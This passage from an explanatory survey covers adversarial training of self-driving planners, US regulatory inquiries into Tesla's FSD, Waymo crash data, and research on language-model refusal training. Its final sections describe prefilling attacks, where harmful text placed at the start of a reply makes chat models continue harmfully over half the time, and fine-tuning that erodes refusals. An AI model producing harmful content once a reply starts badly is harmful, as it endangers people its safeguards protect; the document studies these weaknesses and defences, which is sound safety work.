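The attacks were also aimed at each planner's own weaknesses, while the recovery scenes were not. In another experiment, untargeted scripted threats, paired with solved escapes, cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate by 6.7 points, to 30.8%. Dangerous traffic therefore helped more than recovery data did even without targeting, but most of DiffusionDrive's 18.3-point improvement depended on attacks designed for it.

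SparseDrive benefited more than DiffusionDrive from training on attacks designed for the other planner. Its collision rate fell by 12.3 points to 15.7%, compared with a fall of 15.8 points when it trained on attacks designed for itself. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by only 6.7 points when it trained on SparseDrive's attacks, compared with 18.3 points with its own. That was no better than its result with the scripted threats and solved escapes. A company therefore could not count on a shared library of dangerous scenes to help every planner equally.

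The improvement also varied by type of threat. NeuroNCAP scores each type from 0 to 5, and both planners gained about 1.5 points on threats from the side. Frontal threats remained the hardest, with SparseDrive rising only from 3.69 to 4.01 and DiffusionDrive from 3.22 to 3.86. The scripted threats included oncoming vehicles, and SparseDrive handled frontal threats slightly better when trained on those instead.

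Ordinary driving got little or no worse. In an open-loop test on normal nuScenes recordings, collision rates stayed about the same or fell slightly, and the planned paths moved at most 0.06 metres further from the human driver's. But every generated scene had only one attacker, and none involved a threatening pedestrian or cyclist. Seyam and colleagues also used only one closed-loop simulator, though it created images by a different method from the one used in training, so the planners had not simply adapted to the look of the generated video.

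### The response matters as well as the threat

The near-miss scenes in the table show what can happen when the demonstration doesn't respond to the danger. The researchers made these scenes with the method behind Challenger, an earlier test that makes other vehicles come close to the planner's car without hitting it. The demonstration to copy was the path of the original human driver, who never faced the added vehicle and so didn't react to it.

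DiffusionDrive did not improve with these scenes, and its collision rate was 38.8%, compared with 37.5% before. SparseDrive's rate fell to 19.1%, almost as large an improvement as with scripted threats. The results don't explain this difference, but they show that adding a dangerous car to the scene is not always enough to reduce collisions.

The type of escape mattered less as long as the examples included some evasive action. On the scripted scenes, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 34.3% with escapes from a learned driving model, 33.1% when every example was braking as hard as possible, and 30.8% with solved escapes. Hard braking did well partly because stopping usually avoids a single attacker when there is no other traffic. On a busy road, a car that always stops may be hit from behind or stay in the way of an oncoming vehicle.

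Challenger's test gives a different ranking. Seyam and colleagues cite its finding that planners' collision rates can be up to 26 times higher there than in the standard nuScenes test. But Challenger is an open-loop test, and its reference path is again the one taken by the driver who did not react. DiffusionDrive got its best Challenger score after training on the near misses, but that training left it worst in the closed-loop test. ChauffeurNet's open-loop test was misleading about its planners in the same way.

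### Learning defence from one's own bad paths

Other work suggests that a planner can learn to defend itself to some extent even if no one attacks it in training, provided the data include harmful outcomes. Lin and colleagues started with existing planners and, in simulation, varied only the car's own path by turning, shortening or slightly disturbing the planned route. For each altered path, they recorded how well the car followed its route, stayed in its lane, kept to a suitable speed and avoided collisions.

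They used these records to train an adapter that suggests changes to the planner's path, and a value model that estimates how well each option will turn out. While driving, the system generates 20 options and takes the one with the highest estimate. The researchers tested it in 10 scenes with hostile vehicles. On a scale from 0 to 100 that combines safety, comfort and progress, the adapted planners scored between 56.3 and 74.7, compared with between 4.5 and 24.2 for the original planners.

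Lin and colleagues also compared behaviour cloning on only the safe segments of the same data, which scored 13.5. Another imitation method, trained on the generated data without that filter, scored just 13.1, so the low score is not strong evidence against keeping only safe behaviour. The bigger difference is probably that Lin and colleagues' system estimates the consequences of its options before choosing one.

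Most of its advantage came from completing more of the route, at least 87% compared with 20% for the safe-only clone. Its collision measure was no better. Finishing the route does require avoiding serious collisions, which end a run early, but leaving the road or straying too far from the reference path also ends a run early. With only 10 scenes, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from defence against the other vehicles.

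Unsafe paths can also be useful as examples of what to avoid. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, an automated evaluator looked for paths that ran close to the human driver's but failed a safety test. The researchers chose up to 16 of these for each scene, at an average distance of between 0.3 and 1 metre from the human path, and trained the model to stay away from them. The main penalty for each bad path is

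$$\max(0,\;0.9a-d),$$

where $a$ is its distance from the human driver's path and $d$ is its distance from the path the model predicts. Suppose that the bad path is 0.8 metres from the human one. If the model's path comes within 0.5 metres of the bad path, the penalty is 0.22. If the model copies the human exactly, $d$ equals $a$ and the penalty disappears. Training also reduces this penalty when the model's estimate of its own path is still unreliable.

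The resulting planner scored 4.1% higher than the strongest comparable model on a set of difficult scenes, and slightly higher on routine driving. In a separate simulator, without further training, it had a closed-loop score of 30.6, compared with 27.2 for a similar planner. These modest gains suggest that a model can learn from bad examples without copying them. However, the method cannot teach the planner how to respond to attacks that are missing from the recordings.

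### What happens when the attacker changes tactics

A sceptic could say that training on attacks fixes only the weaknesses those attacks exposed. A planner might learn to avoid one kind of cut-in and remain just as vulnerable to a car that brakes suddenly. An attacker who adapts would then exploit a weakness the training had missed.

Hanselmann and colleagues' junction tests and the NeuroNCAP results are evidence against the strongest version of this objection, because in both cases the planner did better after retraining in dangerous scenes that its training attacks had not produced. But neither set of tests was designed around the retrained planner, and the held-out attacks in *KING* targeted the old one, so none of these results show how easily a new attacker could exploit the retrained planner.

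Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021) tested this directly in *ARC*. They started with a small network that had learned by imitation to follow another car on a motorway, about two seconds behind. A second network drove the car in front and earned more reward as the gap shrank. The researchers limited how sharply the front car could brake, so that a good driver behind it could always avoid a crash.

They then trained the follower against different numbers of attackers. In most versions, they also penalized it for departing from the original network's driving, so that it wouldn't forget how to behave in normal traffic. Finally, they trained new attackers against each finished follower. The table gives the average number of collisions in 2,500 runs with a new attacker, and the average gap in ordinary traffic.

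| How the follower trained | Collisions with a new attacker | Gap in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 | 2.0 s |
| One fixed attacker, no penalty for changing style | 0 | 21.1 s |
| One fixed attacker, with the penalty | 2,490 | 3.3 s |
| One attacker that kept learning | 1,150 | 2.0 s |
| 5 attackers that kept learning | 456 | 2.0 s |
| 25 attackers that kept learning | 78 | 2.0 s |
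| 50 attackers that kept learning | 320 | 2.0 s |

The objection held for training against one fixed attacker. With the penalty, the follower crashed in almost every run against a new attacker, far more often than the original clone, and it also crashed in ordinary traffic. Without the penalty, it never crashed, but only because it stayed almost 600 metres behind the car in front, a gap no passenger would accept.

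Training against 25 attackers that kept adapting reduced collisions by about 90% without changing the normal following distance. The improvement came from the variety of attackers, since training against a single adapting attacker left the follower worse off than imitation alone. Training against 50 attackers worked less well than training against 25. Kuutti and colleagues suggest that each attacker had too little practice, because the total number of training runs stayed the same.

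This supports training against many attackers that adapt as the planner improves. But following one car in a single lane is much simpler than driving through a city, where attackers have far more ways to cause a crash. The follower also learned these defences by making the attackers less successful, not by copying an expert, while the imitation penalty preserved its ordinary driving.

### Why the same lesson may help one planner and not another

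Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, also added attacking vehicles and evasive maneuvers to nuScenes recordings, but they did not aim the attacks at a particular planner. They timed another vehicle to collide with the recorded car on its original route, then calculated a braking or swerving path that would avoid the collision. After checking the attacks and the generated images, they kept 188 scenes and trained two planners on 100 of them.

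SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The other planner, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%. It hit fewer stationary vehicles but crashed slightly more often when a vehicle came from the front or the side. SparseDrive's starting rate is much higher than the 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues' tests, so the results can be compared only within each paper.

UniAD seemed to have learned very well in an open-loop test, but hardly any of the improvement carried over to the closed-loop test. In the open-loop test, on 20 new dangerous scenes, its average distance from the reference escape after three seconds fell from 16.77 metres to 1.99, and its predicted collision rate fell from 9.64% to 3.63%.

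Some of the gap may come from how the planners represent their options. SparseDrive chooses from a set of template paths and then refines them. Theocharous and colleagues added nine templates, based on the new escapes, to its original 18. UniAD had no such templates, so it had to learn the new behaviour entirely by adjusting its network. The researchers treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they didn't test it separately.

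Adding the extra templates without further training raised SparseDrive's collision rate from 52.7% to 57.0%. The rate fell to 28.2% only after training on the dangerous scenes, so SparseDrive needed both the escapes and training in when to use them.

The improvement came with worse performance in ordinary traffic. SparseDrive's path three seconds ahead was on average 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95 before, and its predicted collision rate rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. Its closed-loop performance peaked after the second of five rounds of training on the same dangerous scenes, then declined. The researchers reported results for the second-round version, which may make them look somewhat better than they would on a fresh test.

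### Choosing attacks that a planner can learn from

An attack is not useful for training if the planner cannot avoid it. If a car swerves into the planner's car from the next lane and leaves no room to escape, a planner that learns by imitation has no good action to copy. A planner trained by reinforcement learning receives roughly the same penalty whatever it does, and it may learn to drive timidly everywhere.

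Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, studied dangerous traffic using a planner trained by reinforcement learning in simulated scenes from Waymo recordings. They used a rule-based driver to check whether each attack by another car was survivable, then trained the attack generator to prefer survivable ones. The number of unsurvivable attacks in their comparison fell from 606 to 20. The remaining attacks were about as dangerous as before, with the cars still coming within roughly 0.58 seconds of a collision on average.

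| Training scenes | Crashes in normal traffic | Crashes in adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 40.31% |
| Unrestricted attacks | 15.95% | 35.77% |
| Survivable attacks | 14.79% | 33.27% |
| Survivable attacks, chosen by difficulty | 11.80% | 31.37% |

Training against attacks improved the planner even when some were impossible to survive. Limiting the attacks to survivable ones helped a little more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between training runs, perhaps because 96% of the unrestricted attacks were already survivable. The clearer benefit was faster training, as the planner needed 27% fewer steps to get its crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

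In the last row, training also takes account of what the planner can already do. A separate model predicts the planner's chance of surviving each scene, and training uses scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. A scene with a predicted 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. The model updates its predictions as the planner improves, so training moves away from attacks that have become easy. This addresses part of the sceptic's worry, because the planner doesn't keep practising against the same fixed weakness. But the planner still crashed in almost a third of the adversarial test scenes.

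Imitation can also work against changing attacks if an expert is available during training. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts danger a short way ahead and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. When the combined risk becomes too high, a separately trained driving program takes over. The planner then copies that program's actions, giving more weight to those that appear much better than its own. This resembles DAgger, but the attackers create situations that the planner's own mistakes would not have produced.

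In adversarial versions of 100 test scenes from Waymo recordings, the planner crashed 13.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for standard reinforcement learning and 29.0% for a method that predicted danger but had no expert takeovers. The planner drove without the expert in these tests, so it had learned to handle at least some of the attacks itself. The test scenes were new, but the attacks appear to have been generated the same way as in training. An attacker with a different strategy could still find weaknesses that the expert never had a chance to correct.

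## Choosing good drivers as teachers for cars on public roads

Tesla collects its demonstrations from its customers' cars, which record video as people drive. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* describes how the company chose among these recordings. In a passage that Greenspun (2023) quotes, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says the software should end up better than the average driver because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Workers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Elon Musk told them to look for things "a five-star Uber driver would do", and Tesla trained its network on those clips. The network had analysed 10 million frames of video by early 2023, and the team found that it needed at least a million clips to work well. Earlier versions of the software had chosen the car's path by following rules, according to Tesla North's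 *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023).

Shroff's wording suggests that Tesla judged the driver and not the surroundings. A driver who brakes smoothly for a van that runs a red light has driven well, and that clip would teach defensive driving. But passengers also give five stars for a comfortable ride, and an emergency stop is uncomfortable even when it saves a life. A grader who marked down every hard stop would create the same gap as the filter in the junction example. It's unclear from the quoted passage how the workers graded such clips. Tesla also keeps its training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how many of the chosen clips show another driver driving dangerously.

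### What US regulators are investigating

Tesla sells its most capable driver-assistance software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite the name, the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for the driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has several inquiries into FSD.

One NHTSA inquiry concerns Teslas that break traffic law while driving themselves. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025), which opened the inquiry in October 2025, lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In most of the reports, the car either went through a red light, in some cases after coming to a complete stop, or moved into a lane meant for oncoming traffic. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken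 action. According to EVMagz, the count had risen to 80 by December 2025, made up of 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four media accounts. The inquiry was still at its preliminary stage in March 2026, when NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 13 April to finish answering its questions.

These are faults in the car's own driving. A shortage of defensive examples would not obviously cause them, since good drivers stop at red lights and the recordings must contain a huge number of those stops. A model could still learn the wrong lesson from those stops, for instance that a car stopped at a junction soon moves off again, much as the clone in the yellow-light example learned to keep braking. This is a guess, and NHTSA has not given a cause.

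FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare, fog or dust can blind them. Another inquiry, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its view had deteriorated or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an update to the software for detecting a poor view might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also thinks that limits in Tesla's records may have led to under-reporting.

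In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, a step that usually comes before a recall (Electrek, *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*). The inquiry was still open on 2 July, when NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of further questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

The visibility crashes involve other vehicles, but NHTSA doesn't describe those vehicles as behaving badly. The problem also differs from the one Seyam and colleagues found in simulation, where planners detected a threatening car and hit it anyway. A car can't avoid a vehicle it hasn't detected, so more recordings of skilful evasive manoeuvres would not fix the visibility problem.

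The newest file covers a petition, which NHTSA began evaluating in October 2026, alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, with no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is right, the fault is again in the car's own driving.

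Some fatal crashes are harder to classify. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports on two in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. The car was at fault if it stopped for no reason, but if it stopped for a hazard ahead, this may have been a defensive response that went wrong. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public records. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three more crashes in which Tesla's software was reported as engaged, and those federal records are also redacted.

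Driver-assistance software can be "engaged" in a crash that it didn't cause. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that after a Tesla drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system.

None of these inquiries focuses on how Tesla's software responds to a reckless driver, but that doesn't show that it responds well. People complain to a regulator when their own car runs a red light, but if somebody else runs the light and hits them, they are more likely to blame that driver. The person supervising FSD may also brake in time to prevent a crash that would have been reported. The files are therefore much more likely to reveal the car's own misconduct than its failures to protect itself from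 other drivers. No one outside Tesla can trace a crash in the files to a clip that a grader kept or threw away.

### Testing a car on other people's mistakes

Waymo tests its car's defensive driving directly. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and Waymo's car has to brake or swerve urgently. The car is always in the "responder role", meaning that someone else started the conflict. The surprises range from the ordinary, such as a sudden lane change, to the extreme, such as a driver speeding through a light that has been red for some time.

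The researchers drew the scenarios from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own test driving, and experts' knowledge of the area where the cars would operate. They staged many of them on a test track, recorded the car's sensor data, and built simulations from the recordings. They could then test new software on the same events without staging them again. Over time they generated more of the sensor data artificially, especially for events that are hard to stage. Both kinds of simulation include realistic sensor noise, so the car may detect the threat late, as it might on a road.

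Hanselmann and colleagues used a rule-based driver to exclude unavoidable crashes. Waymo instead compares its car with NIEON (non-impaired, eyes on conflict), a model of a sober human driver who is already looking at the conflict. Data on real drivers determine how quickly the model reacts and how it brakes or steers.

No real driver meets this demanding standard all the time, because everybody sometimes looks away from the road. The model also gets three attempts at each scenario (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right), and only the best result counts, whereas a person would have to pick one. In an earlier study, Waymo's researchers put the model in the responder role in reconstructions of real fatal collisions, and it prevented 84% of the risk of serious injury. This figure is for the model driver, not Waymo's car.

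To pass, the Waymo car must do at least about as well as the model driver in each group of related scenarios. Scenarios are grouped by the type of conflict and by who else is involved, such as a cyclist or another car. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one group contains 100 cut-ins and the model driver crashes in ten of them. A Waymo car that crashes in eight could pass on that measure, even if the model driver avoided two of those eight crashes. But the car couldn't make up for poor results with cyclists by doing very well with cars. The real scoring also depends on how serious the injuries would probably be.

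Waymo used these tests, along with other methods, to decide when its cars were ready to carry passengers without a human driver in Phoenix and San Francisco. The tests don't weight scenarios by how often they happen, so passing them doesn't establish a crash rate. They also leave out sensor failures, which Waymo examines separately. The other road user follows a scenario that engineers chose in advance, so the tests don't cover road users who adapt to exploit the car.

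### Crashes over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% figure is based on only about three serious crashes, compared with about 57 expected of human drivers. The table gives the crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault.

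| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
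| All others | 20 | 3 | −85% |

The single-vehicle figure mostly reflects the car's own conduct, because usually nobody else was involved. Crashes between vehicles also depend on how well the car avoids collisions that others cause. A rough calculation can separate the two. The human figures include every vehicle in a crash, so a collision between two cars counts twice. Suppose one driver causes each collision and the other is caught up in it. A car that never caused a collision, but was only average at avoiding those caused by others, would then be in about half as many as a typical human driver.

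At junctions, that would mean about 202 crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 15. Well-behaved driving alone can't easily explain such a large difference. Waymo's cars must also have avoided many collisions that other drivers would have caused, or been less exposed to them. Some of this may come from defensive driving, such as slowing down early or staying out of awkward positions, and some may come from choosing routes with fewer difficult turns. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but that would not fully correct for the choice of turns.

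Rear-end crashes look very different. Waymo had 88, close to half of 169, which is roughly what we would expect from a car that hardly ever runs into anyone but gets hit from behind as often as everyone else. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) supports this reading with federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, which cover all US operators of driverless cars, though most of the vehicles were Waymo's. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck the other vehicle only about once for every eight times it was struck. For human drivers the two are equal by definition. If the same ratio applied to Waymo's 88 crashes, its cars were struck in about 78 of them.

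A driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car approaching too fast from behind, so it would not be surprising if driverless cars were poor at avoiding rear-end crashes. A car might also cause some of these crashes by braking abruptly. Jang looked for signs of this and found none in how the cars were moving. Of the driverless cars in rear-end crashes, 52% were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Sharp braking may still have contributed, since a car can be hit while it is slowing down.

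In other types of crash, the driverless cars had stopped much more often than human drivers had. When two vehicles were crossing each other's paths at a junction, 20% of the driverless cars were stationary at impact, compared with 0.4% of human-driven ones. In sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the figures were 65% and 6%. This is what we would expect if the cars often noticed the danger and braked but were hit anyway. It could also mean that stopping is sometimes the wrong response, because a stationary car is still in the way. Jang used a language model to sort the crashes into types from the operators' written descriptions. The model's labels matched the official coding in only about three quarters of the cases that could be checked, so we can't conclude much from small differences between types.

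### How far the crash figures go

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The comparison therefore shows that the cars do better than today's drivers as a whole, but not that they are better than the attentive driver in the collision tests. A crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. The human figures also exclude freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

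The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, reached a similar overall result from about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers did, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But in Austin they had a higher rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a different period and a different kind of crash, so both results may be correct.

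Tesla has published nothing that allows the same comparison. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, told NHTSA that Tesla appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla, among other things, for the miles its cars had driven each month in each driving mode. Even with those numbers, a crash rate for FSD would reflect both the software and the human supervising it, unlike the rate for Waymo's cars, which have nobody at the wheel.

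Even a fair comparison between the companies would not show the effect of choosing good demonstrators, because the companies' systems also differ in other ways. Waymo's cars use several kinds of sensor, while Tesla's rely on cameras. Waymo also has the simulator training, the Critic and the separate safety check described earlier. Any of these could provide defences that the human demonstrators never showed. To isolate the effect of choosing demonstrators, researchers would have to train the same system on differently filtered recordings, as Lu and colleagues did with a clone that they tested only in simulation.

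## Language models trained to refuse harmful requests

Researchers can compare different training data more easily with language models than with cars, because they can retrain a small model cheaply and test it on hundreds of requests without endangering anyone. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took a chat model that already refused harmful requests and trained it further on a kind of example that its developers had probably never included.

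A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The reply so far is therefore part of the model's next input, much as a robot's last movement affects its next camera image.

Developers first train a base model on a huge collection of text, and it learns to continue whatever text it receives. Refusal training then teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Part of this training is usually behaviour cloning, which language-model developers call supervised fine-tuning. People write good replies, and the model learns to predict them token by token. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and receives more reward for better ones.

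In refusal training, well-behaved demonstrators respond to misbehaving users. When a user asks how to break into a house, for example, the demonstrator declines from the first word. The model does learn a defence against such users, who have no equivalent in recordings of calm traffic. But the data don't contain replies that begin to help and then stop. Qi and colleagues point out that it would be unnatural for a person to write one, since somebody who intends to refuse has no reason to start by complying. The Super Mario Bros. demonstrations had a similar gap because the planner always jumped in good time.

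### A refusal that depends on its opening

Qi and colleagues studied Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, small models that are now several generations old. They gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The chat version of Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

These stock phrases greatly reduce harmful replies even in base models, which have had no refusal training. Llama's base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so refusal training could achieve a lot just by getting them to start one.

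To test for this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model on the same harmful replies, measuring how far the two models' predictions differed at each token. The difference was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. They call this shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a whole harmful reply shows why it can look safe:

$$P(\text{harmful reply})=P(\text{first token})\times P(\text{the rest}\mid\text{first token}).$$

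Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the base model gives the first token of a harmful reply a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the reply a probability of 0.9 given that token. The whole reply then has a probability of 0.45. If training cuts the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the probability of the whole reply falls to 0.0009. The trained model will do very well in any test that lets it start its own replies, but once a reply has started badly, it will continue just as the base model would.

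The real models behaved similarly. As the researchers put more harmful text in the reply beforehand, the rate at which the chat models continued harmfully rose from near zero to over 50%. The models could refuse a harmful request, but they recovered poorly once a reply had started harmfully. In driving, those two skills mattered on different occasions, but a hostile user can exploit a model's weak recovery by looking for ways to cause the first mistake.

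*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training concentrates on the opening of a refusal even though the examples contain complete refusals. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict the rest fairly well. The logarithmic penalty used in behaviour cloning is close to zero for tokens the model expects, so training on the later tokens changes the model little.

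Lyu and colleagues' proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain. In the Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off well short of certainty. The effect is therefore probably weaker in practice than in the proof. They conclude that training should teach a model to recover at any point in a reply, because protecting the opening, or even a longer stretch after it, is not enough.

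Newer models also seem to rely heavily on a small part of their output. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, including "cannot" and "but", that the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B favoured more than its base version did when answering harmful requests. Making these tokens more likely cut the rate of harmful replies from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens had almost no effect. The experiment tested which words matter rather than where they appear, so it supports the finding about stock phrases more directly than the finding about depth. But *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current language models as shallow in Qi and colleagues' sense.

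### Why reinforcement learning rarely reaches the gap

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own replies instead of a person's, which might seem to solve the problem. Learning from its own behavior worked for the kart in Super Tux Kart, which at first fell off the track often enough to give DAgger plenty of mistakes to correct.

A model that refuses immediately rarely makes such mistakes. If it starts to comply with one harmful request in 10,000, it would need to recover only about five times in 50,000 practice replies, so the reward would barely affect how it behaves after a bad start. As Qi and colleagues put it, a model that has learned to open with a refusal can hardly be penalized for relying on that shortcut. As the model gets better at refusing immediately, it therefore gets less practice at stopping after it has started to comply. The same difficulty arose in the theory of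 games, where skilled demonstrators deterred the attacks that a learner needed to see.

In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Before further training, an 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers to 58% of harmful requests. Reinforcement learning raised this to 97%. When the model had to continue from another model's unsafe reasoning, the same training raised its score from 45% to 79%. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 99% when it reasoned from scratch and 81% when it continued from unsafe reasoning.

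Reinforcement learning therefore improved recovery about as much as it improved ordinary refusals, but recovery had started from a lower level. After training, both models still gave unsafe answers to about a fifth of the requests when given a bad start. Both had been fairly unsafe before training, so they probably made some mistakes they could learn from during it. A model that already refuses almost everything harmful would make fewer such mistakes.

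### Examples that start badly and end in a refusal

Qi and colleagues wrote the missing examples themselves. Each of these "safety recovery examples" contains a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful reply and then a refusal. The switch to the refusal is abrupt, often in the middle of a sentence, and the resulting text isn't coherent English. Neither human writers nor a model practising on its own would be likely to produce it.

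The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in their tests. For each one, they generated a refusal with the chat version of Llama-2-7B and a harmful reply with a copy of the model whose safety training had been undone. In half of the training examples, the refusal came straight after the request, as usual. In the other half, it came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful reply, with every length equally likely.

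They then trained the chat model further to minimise

$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\right]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\right].$$

In the first term, $x$ is the harmful request, $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful reply and $r$ is the refusal. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model learns to write the refusal that follows them but isn't trained to write the harmful tokens themselves. The second term uses ordinary requests $x'$ and the original model's own replies $y'$ to keep the model's other behavior from changing.

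The table shows how often each version continued harmfully, depending on how much harmful text the reply already contained.

| Harmful tokens already in the reply | Original model | With recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The harmful text in these tests came from a different model, a version of GPT-3.5, so the improvement did not depend on recognising the style of the training examples. The model also became more resistant to two attacks that didn't put harmful text into the reply, though the gains were smaller. On the same 330 requests, the success rate of one attack fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, and that of the other fell from 54.9% to 11.3%.

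The recovery examples also made the safety training more durable. Customers often train a chat model further, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data are harmless. After further training on summaries of conversations, the original model gave harmful replies to 23.4% of the test requests, up from 1.5%, while the model trained with recovery examples did so for only 2.1%. Training on deliberately harmful data still raised the rate to 55.2% for the model with recovery examples, compared with 88.9% for the original.

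The retrained model was only slightly less useful than the original. On a test of everyday instructions, a judge preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the original model. That test might not reveal whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Qi and colleagues had to add their examples to a finished model because Meta's safety data and training process were not public. They thought it would be better to include the examples from the start, so the results may understate what the method can do.

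### A comparison with DAgger

Recovery examples and DAgger both pair a bad situation with the right response, but they get the situations and responses in different ways.

| | DAgger | Safety recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the bad situations | The learner, by acting | A designer, by cutting harmful replies short |
| Whose errors they contain | The current learner's | Those of a copy without safety training |
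| Who supplies the response | An expert, asked about each situation | The original chat model, whose refusals are ready in advance |
| Whether the data keep up with the learner | Yes, with new situations every round | No, the 256 requests and replies stay the same |
| How ordinary skills survive | All the earlier data stay in use | Half the safety examples start normally, and ordinary requests get most of the weight |

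The designer can put the model into situations it would almost never reach by itself, which helps when mistakes are rare but serious. But the designer has to guess what the model's own mistakes will look like. Waymo's researchers faced the same trade-off when they shifted the car's position in ChauffeurNet's training examples.

The designer's job is easier with language than with driving in one respect, because the same refusal is a reasonable response to almost any harmful beginning, whether it is three words long or 80. A car avoiding another driver may need to brake in one case and accelerate in the next, so the designer would have to work out a new response each time. Qi and colleagues' success with so few examples therefore doesn't suggest that a few hundred would be enough for driving.

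### Training reasoning models from bad starts

More recent methods keep the bad starts but leave the model to work out a good response itself. Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, begins some practice attempts with flawed reasoning from another model. This reasoning is unsafe when the request is harmful and leans towards refusal when the request is harmless. RECAP then rewards the model being trained based only on its final answer.

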